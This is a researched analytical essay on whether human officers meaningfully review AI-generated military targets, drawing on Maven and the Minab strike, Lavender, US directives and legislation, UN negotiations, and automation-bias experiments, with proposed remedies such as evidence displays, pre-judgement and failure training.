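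The 86 seconds is a calculation, not a measurement of what happened at Central Command. Planners prepare many targets long before a war, so officers may have reviewed some of the 1,000 over weeks or months, though an early review doesn't help if the building has changed since. Several people may also look at the same target in turn, and one target may contain a dozen buildings.

Reviewers also needn't divide their time equally. A lone reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of 900 easy targets, such as radars in the desert, would have almost ten minutes for each of the other 100. This is sensible if the reviewer can tell which targets are doubtful. An outdated record makes this harder, because a school marked as part of a naval base looks like an easy case.

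### Lavender and permission to refuse

The best-known dispute over whether officers really review a machine's targets concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an account based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Keating summarises the report as saying that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Some of the officers interviewed described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

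If a tenth of the software's 37,000 choices were wrong, it would have picked 3,700 people by mistake. Checking each person's sex would catch only the mistakes where the software had picked a woman.

The army denied this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts of the approval process could be partly true, since an army's rules can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. As with Minab, computer records of each review would settle much of the dispute, but only the army could release them.

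Just Security illustrates overreliance on AI with reports that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as though they were human decisions. But +972's sources also said the army had given general approval for using Lavender's lists, without requiring officers to check why the system had selected someone. If so, an officer who approved a target in 20 seconds was doing what the army allowed, whatever that officer thought of the software. Automation bias may have made this easier to accept, but teaching officers about bias would not have changed the policy.

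Later reporting focused more on policy. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the army had loosened its rules at the start of the war, allowing mid-ranking officers to order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. It also found that officers often estimated the danger to civilians with a crude statistical model. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had acted lawfully. An officer with a perfectly accurate list of militants could still have killed many civilians under those rules.

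American officers may also feel discouraged from refusing. The Star-Telegram piece points out that the Pentagon had dismissed its top military lawyers before the Iran war, and that Hegseth had promised "no stupid rules of engagement". Officers who think their superiors regard review as an obstacle have less reason to hold up a strike, although neither fact shows that anyone kept quiet about a doubtful target.

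### When a refusal doesn't last

An operator's refusal works most reliably when the weapon cannot fire without approval. If the weapon fires unless someone stops it, the refusal works only if it comes before the weapon fires.

Removing a target from a list may only postpone the strike. Suppose an officer removes a school from today's list but nobody corrects the database. The software may propose the school again tomorrow, to an officer who doesn't know about the first decision. If each day's reviewer has an 80% chance of catching the error, there is a 67% chance that somebody approves the strike within five days. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school had no effect for a similar reason.

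Armies also need records to find out whether human review makes any difference. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, journalists asked the Pentagon about civilians killed in Iraq in 2024 by strikes that reportedly used AI, and it replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If the Pentagon doesn't know whether software proposed a target, it can't compare how often people approve good and bad proposals.

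### What defenders of automation can reply

People make mistakes without machines too, as they did with the Minab database and in the Australian cadet experiment. A fair test would compare strikes that people approve on a machine's advice with strikes that people plan alone.

Lauren Kahn, who co-authored the aeroplane experiments, agrees that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security. But *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) also argues that more human control can make a system less safe. For example, when an F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier by catapult, its computer sets the angle for a safe climb. Pilots keep their hands off the stick, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual says "the pilot should attempt to remain out of the loop" but should monitor the launch closely.

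A catapult launch is a good example of a task where people should interfere less. The Navy has done it many thousands of times, and everyone can see whether the aircraft climbed away safely. Judgments about who is inside a building have neither that track record nor such a visible outcome. The catapult example supports giving a machine control where it has proved better than people, but it does not show that human approval of strikes is unnecessary.

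Kahn also argues that armed forces can control their members' behaviour through testing, training and doctrine more than most organisations can. The rules commanders set may therefore matter more than any one reviewer's bias.

In an invented example, commanders allow strikes only on targets that the software scores above 0.95. It proposes 300 targets, 3 of them wrong, and a careless reviewer catches one error, so 2 wrong strikes go ahead. If the commanders lower the threshold to 0.7, the software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a diligent reviewer who catches 80 errors still lets 20 through. The careless reviewer with the higher threshold allows fewer wrong strikes, both in number and as a share of all strikes. But the higher threshold also excludes about 600 real targets, which a commander in a major war might not accept.

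### What American rules require

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to judge each strike, since a commander can exercise judgment by setting the area, time and type of target in advance.

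The directive's other provisions cover some of the conditions for control better than others:

| What control requires | What the directive provides |
|---|---|
| Information | Technology and data sources that relevant staff can audit |
| Understanding | Training in what the system can and can't do, including when an enemy interferes |
| Time | Limits on how long an engagement may last, but no minimum time for review |
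| Willingness and permission to refuse | A duty to use the weapon with care and obey the law of war |
| A refusal that works | Clear procedures for switching functions off |

The flexible wording is useful because a level of judgement appropriate for a ship under missile attack would be far too low for a planned strike on a city. But the phrase has lacked a clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), so it is hard to say when a unit has broken the rule.

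The larger gap is that the directive excludes decision support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this exclusion rests on a mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person still makes the final choice. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive, name a person accountable for each engagement that uses AI recommendations, and have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Such review would be difficult at 1,000 targets a day unless the Pentagon added staff or slowed down.

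It was also unclear in 2026 how long the existing rule would last. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo in January had "apparently removed" the human-judgement requirement. Liang, writing months later, described the requirement as established and said the January memo implied only that the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints. Liang's reading seems more likely to be right, since the public text of the directive had not changed.

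After the White House ordered a rewrite in June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the 90-day deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had properly analysed the risks. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision support systems.

Several members of Congress want the law to require human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgement, which is stronger than requiring systems to be designed to allow it. According to Liang, operators would also need ways to intervene, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind their target selection. Those records would help with the problem the Pentagon described after the 2024 strikes.

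In July three House members introduced a separate bill, the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) says it is meant to ensure that humans make the final decision on lethal force. But the bill calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), and the "or" could allow a supervisor who only watches. The Small Wars Journal article argues that control can't be reduced to "who clicks last".

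Congress heard a similar argument on 16 September, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), mentions decision support systems and the erosion of meaningful human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, so its officials did not have to explain how their reviews work.

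### Automation bias in international texts

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and so reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training can help officers understand a system, but it can't give them more time or a second source of information.

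Diplomats have also discussed the problem in United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Kahn notes that the talks' "rolling text", a draft that negotiators keep revising, refers to automation bias. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch praised the draft in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for combining prohibitions and regulations with an emphasis on the role of humans. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the expert group then adopted a heavily weakened report.

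The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from midway through the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Løvold reports that the proposal was weakened over the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and they were removed by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports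 that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Even the stronger proposal might not have covered Maven, because the negotiations were about autonomous weapons and Maven leaves the decision to a person.

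## What interfaces, procedures and training can restore

Whatever diplomats agree about autonomous weapons, officers will go on approving targets that software proposes. Armed forces can change what those officers see on the screen, which parts of the work they do themselves, in what order they do it, and how they train. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but often on students or volunteers:

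| Remedy | Who took part in the main tests |
|---|---|
| Showing the evidence for and against a threat | US Navy officers in a simulator |
| Showing how reliable the machine is | Civilians, and soldiers in related work |
| Showing a machine's reasoning and uncertainty | Civilians |
| Automating the information but not the choice | Mostly students |
| Handing a task back to people at intervals | Civilians |
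| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Civilians online |
| Practising with a machine that fails | Students |
| Comparing one's judgement with that of experts | US service members |
| Software that rechecks intelligence | No published test |

### A decision aid for warship captains

The US Navy started its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme in response to the *Vincennes* shoot-down. The researchers began by watching experienced teams handle difficult air-defence scenarios with their usual equipment. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later.

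The programme then built a prototype aid for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons under the captain. The designers chose to turn numbers that the ship's computers already held into pictures, rather than filter the data or automate the decision. One panel drew a track's altitude and distance from the ship over time, and replayed that history whenever an officer selected the track. Officers could therefore see whether an aircraft was climbing without having to remember its earlier altitude.

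Another panel, the "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against treating a track as a threat, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment. For an unidentified aircraft, a closing course and no answer on the radio might be evidence of a threat, while a steady climb along an air route might be evidence against it. One assumption might be that the aircraft carries a weapon, which a friendly pilot nearby could check. The panel makes contrary evidence harder to overlook, although it can't show an airliner's timetable if nobody has loaded it.

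Eight expert Navy teams tried an early version of the aid in a simulator, each doing two scenarios with it and two without. With the aid, the officers identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, and took more of the required defensive actions against imminent threats in time. They also spent less time asking each other for basic data. Late in a scenario, they identified critical contacts about equally well with or without the aid, perhaps because the threats had become obvious, but earlier identification still matters a lot when a crew has only a few minutes to respond.

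The trial is some of the best evidence in this field because the participants were real tactical officers. An attack on an airliner prompted the programme, but the published results don't count how often teams fired on neutral or friendly aircraft. Encouragingly, the officers thought the evidence panel would help prevent such mistakes, but this is only their opinion, and they used the panel less than those designed for a quick look. Morrison and colleagues could not measure what each panel contributed, and they don't report what happened when the aid's assessment was wrong.

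### The final TADMUS trial

The last experiment combined the aid with training. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) analysed 96 Navy officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams had the training and the aid, which only the two senior officers used, and eight had neither. A rater who didn't know which teams had been trained judged that the trained teams communicated and exchanged information better.

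The main measure was an efficiency score:

E = (P − W) / √2

P is the team's performance and W is one person's reported workload, both in standard deviations from the average. If a team performs half a standard deviation above average, a member who reports a workload half a standard deviation below average scores 0.71. Senior officers averaged 0.20 with the aid and −0.32 without it. The difference was much smaller for the other four members of each team, who averaged −0.05 with the training and 0.08 without it.

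Everyone in a team received the same performance score, so a difference between senior officers and the rest of their team can come only from workload. The senior officers with the aid reported less workload than their crews, while those without it reported more. The lighter workload is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the aid improved command decisions. A separate analysis of the experiment did find better decisions.

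The gap in efficiency was also largest for actions that were correct but late. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the trained teams were more deliberate. Deliberation would help a crew about to fire on an airliner but could be fatal to one under missile attack. The researchers could not assign teams at random, and no team in this comparison had only the aid or only the training, so nobody can say which of the two produced the results.

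Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, estimated that all the programme's training would take about twelve and a half hours. They cut it to five and a half, plus a 45-minute tutorial for the two officers with the aid. A ship's crew can spare that much time. However, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven has more than 100,000 users. Training each of them for five and a half hours would take 550,000 hours, or about 275 years of full-time work. The Pentagon would have to decide who needs the training most, and the officers who approve strikes are the obvious first group.

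### Showing how far to trust the machine

The TADMUS aid showed evidence about the aircraft, but a display can also show how reliable the machine is. In 2011 Heather Neyedli, Justin Hollands and Greg Jamieson tested two ways of doing this with a combat identification aid like the one in the 2009 shooting experiment, where people did better if they knew the aid's reliability. One display combined the target's identity and the aid's reliability in a single symbol, and the other used two separate symbols. People relied on the aid more appropriately with the single symbol, perhaps because an operator in a hurry can read the identity without looking at the reliability beside it.

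Gardony et al. recommend frequencies, such as "1 out of 10", over percentages because they are easier to understand, especially for people who are uncomfortable with numbers.

Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, gave soldiers a detector that was more likely to pick out one kind of target than another. Hollands told Motherboard, for *can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, that people in the project detected targets much better with such a detector, whichever kind of target it was biased toward. Hollands added that if they knew about the bias, they were more likely to identify targets in line with it.

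That can be good or bad, because the chance that a highlighted person is an enemy depends on how common enemies are, as with the air-defence flags. A soldier who learned to trust the detector on a range full of enemies would shoot far too readily in a street where most people are civilians.

An overall accuracy figure can also hide the conditions in which a machine fails. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from an aid that was right half the time. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. An operator who knows only the 50% figure has no more reason to follow the aid than to guess, but one who knows how weather affects it can use it well. The experiment's main finding was that useful information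 from the aid helped people adjust their trust, while humanlike touches did not.

The age of the data may be the most useful thing to show a targeting officer. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a simulated drone search in which the display shows the age of the data behind a cue and the number of sensors that contributed. A note beside the Minab record saying that the last image was seven years old would have given an officer a better reason to stop than a confidence score.

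Displays of a machine's reliability are easy to draw but hard to keep accurate, because somebody has to measure the machine's performance again whenever conditions change. A reliability figure measured in a different war could be worse than none, because operators might assume it describes the machine's current performance.

### When an explanation makes things worse

A machine can also show why it recommends something. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model for this, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At the first level the machine shows its goal and plan, at the second its reasoning, and at the third the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is. A route planner might recommend a northern route for a drone, show that this route avoids a known radar, and predict that the drone will arrive in twelve minutes,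 while noting that it has only old weather data.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues, including Chen, tested the model in 2016. Thirty people directed groups of unmanned vehicles with a software agent that proposed two plans and sometimes recommended the worse one. As the display added the agent's reasoning and then its uncertainty, people got better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. They also trusted the agent more, which did no harm in this case.

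*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes a target recognition task in which high transparency led to the best performance when the aid was reliable and the worst when it was unreliable. Complacency is one possible reason. The paper also cites a driving study in which extra spoken messages overloaded people, and another study in which transparency reduced the harm from an unreliable aid.

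Much of this disagreement probably arises because some explanations help people check the advice and others don't. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

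Suppose software labels a building a weapons store "because lorries arrive at night". Lorries also arrive at bakeries at night, so this explanation doesn't help an officer who can't see the lorries tell the two apart, though it may make the officer more confident. If the software instead opens the three video clips it relied on, with their dates, the officer can look for crates or bread. Watching the clips takes longer than reading a reason, so they help only if the officer has time to open them.

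Language models can produce persuasive explanations with very little effort. CSET, the Georgetown centre that compared Aegis with Patriot, warned commanders in 2025 that these models can present false information confidently and make up justifications for it. A fluent paragraph about why a building is a military target should therefore carry very little weight unless it points to evidence an officer can inspect.

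### Leaving people some of the work

Another remedy is to automate the gathering of information and leave the decisions to people. The command-post experiment by Rovira and colleagues and the pooled experiments on the degree of automation support this, at least where the information is reliable. A headquarters could have software collect every image, note and business listing about a building, then have an officer decide what the building is.

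Showing operators the evidence without a label or suggested weapon gives up some of the speed for which armies buy the software, and the trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure remains. But the software could treat targets differently, showing a label and a suggested weapon for a radar in the desert and only the evidence for a building in a town.

Returning a task to the operator from time to time can also help them notice automation failures. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people did a simulated flying task for three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engines. Everyone was poor at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engines by hand for 10 minutes. After the automation took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants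 who had not done the engine task by hand.

Ten minutes in ninety is not much time, but the experiment measured attention within a single sitting. It doesn't show whether occasional practice would preserve an analyst's ability to work out what a building is for. That seems likely, since recent practice predicted how accurately airline pilots flew by hand, but targeting by hand takes far longer than watching an engine gauge. If an officer needs 15 minutes to review a target with software and three hours to build one without it, doing one target in twenty by hand would raise the total work by 55%. A headquarters would hardly have time for that in the first week of a war, but it would in peacetime, when it could also check the results without rushing.

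### Judging before seeing the answer

An officer who sees the label "weapons store" before assessing the building may look for weapons. If officers have to write down what they think the building is before the label appears, any disagreement between their own assessment and the label is at least visible.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of presenting AI advice with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. In one design people answered before seeing the advice, in another they had to wait for it, and in the third they had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. People liked the most effective designs least, and the designs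 mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking.

An army can order officers to use a design they dislike, but an officer who finds entering the first answer a nuisance may type "military" every time without thinking.

Judging before seeing the machine's advice also does not protect people when the evidence is poor. People in the robot experiment answered first, but they could no longer look at the evidence, and they reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed. A first judgement is worth defending only if the person can go back to the evidence behind it. The opposite risk is that people become attached to their first answer and reject better advice.

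For planned strikes, the time needed to judge each target is manageable. If an officer can judge a building in 10 minutes, 1,000 buildings take about 167 hours, which 14 people can cover in one twelve-hour shift. A crew facing a ballistic missile does not have time for this kind of review.

A second reviewer can also judge a building before seeing its label. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of outdated records. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%. If they use the same database and pictures, the figure may stay close to 40%. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students caught no more errors than students working alone. The second reviewer should therefore get the building's coordinates without the label, use different sources, and answer the question "What is this?" rather than "Do you agree that this is a naval building?" No published experiment has tested this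 arrangement on a targeting staff, so the argument for it relies on the arithmetic and on the pairs' failure to outperform individuals.

### Practising with failures and with experts

Telling people that a machine can fail does little by itself. In a 2008 experiment by Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, and the rest only heard that it might. Those who had seen the failures later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, though still not everything they should have. Bahner and colleagues concluded that such training reduces complacency but doesn't remove it.

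The sample was small, but the method is cheap and suits military exercises. However, an officer who has practised with false labels may learn to check labels and still trust the software when it gives no warning. People's reliance on an alarm is separate from their reliance on its absence, so exercises should also include problems that the software fails to flag, such as a few outdated records in a target list. The mix of cases matters as much as the number, as it did in the *Vincennes* crew's exercises.

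ShadowBox, a method that Gary Klein developed from an idea by the New York fire officer Neil Hintze, trains judgement more directly. A trainee reads a scenario that stops at several points, and at each one ranks a few options, such as what to do next or which information to look for, and writes down why. The trainee then sees how a small panel of experts ranked the same options and why. Because the experts don't need to be present, the method is much cheaper than an apprenticeship.

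In an evaluation published by Klein and a colleague in 2016, American service members who received about half a day's training ranked options roughly a quarter closer to the experts' rankings than people without the training did. The scenarios tested a military skill, dealing with civilians. But Klein sells the method, and the test measured only agreement with experts, so its value depends on how good the experts' judgment was.

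ShadowBox is seriously limited for targeting because an army may have no proven experts at judging who is inside a building. If so, the training could spread the mistakes of the panel whose judgments trainees study. It would be safer to use it to teach habits whose value is clear, such as asking how old a photograph is.

### What institutions can require

In 2022 the US National Academies published a report on human-AI teams for the Air Force, written by a committee that Endsley chaired. It concluded that people would need to manage AI for the foreseeable future, and set out a long programme of research on awareness, trust, interfaces and training. That was a fair response to thin evidence, but it gives commanders who already use Maven little to act on.

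CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use a decision support system, and that operators in lethal operations pass an examination before they use one. Units would renew their certification regularly. Each would also have an officer responsible for AI, who would record the system's flaws and users' mistakes the way armed forces already record accidents.

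Nobody has tested these measures together. The records seem the most valuable, because without them the Pentagon can't tell whether the other measures work. The examination could also be useful if it includes wrong recommendations and measures how many the officer catches. If it only asks officers to define automation bias, a unit could get full marks and still approve every recommendation.

Each unit would have to give up a post for an officer responsible for AI, who might do little more than sign forms. The officer's usefulness would depend largely on whether they could stop the unit from using a system. CSET recommends that the officer report problems to a higher authority, which is slower than stopping use directly.

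### Maven after Minab

After the Minab strike, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The US military has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

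These functions could catch the kind of error that killed the children at Minab, because software that compares the military record with satellite images and business listings should detect the discrepancy. It would work much less well for a building that has changed its use but not its appearance, such as a warehouse where families are sheltering. If nobody has photographed the families or written about them online, the sources will all wrongly show an ordinary warehouse, and the software will find no discrepancy.

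Maven also can't correct the military's official databases, so a wrong entry can come back after an officer has removed the target from a list. Part of the problem lies outside the software, because a flag is of little use to an officer with no time to read it. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, cites officials who said the Pentagon's investigation also found compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

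Whether the new functions lead people to check less depends on what officers do with the targets that Maven doesn't flag. In an invented example, a list of 1,000 targets contains 5 outdated records. Without the software's recheck, officers examine the list themselves and catch 2, so 3 get through. With the recheck, the software flags 40 targets, including 4 of the 5 errors, and the other 36 flags are false alarms. If officers examine every flag properly, at most 1 error gets through. If they grow tired of false alarms and dismiss half the flags without looking, about 2 of the 4 flagged errors get through. If they have also stopped checking the unflagged targets, the fifth error gets through too, and the total is 3, the same as without the recheck.

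Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before it had these functions. Because that belief is now partly right, it will be harder to persuade people not to rely on the software. The published accounts give no figure for how many outdated records the new version finds or misses. Central Command could test both the software and its officers by planting a few outdated records in exercise target lists and counting how many each catches.
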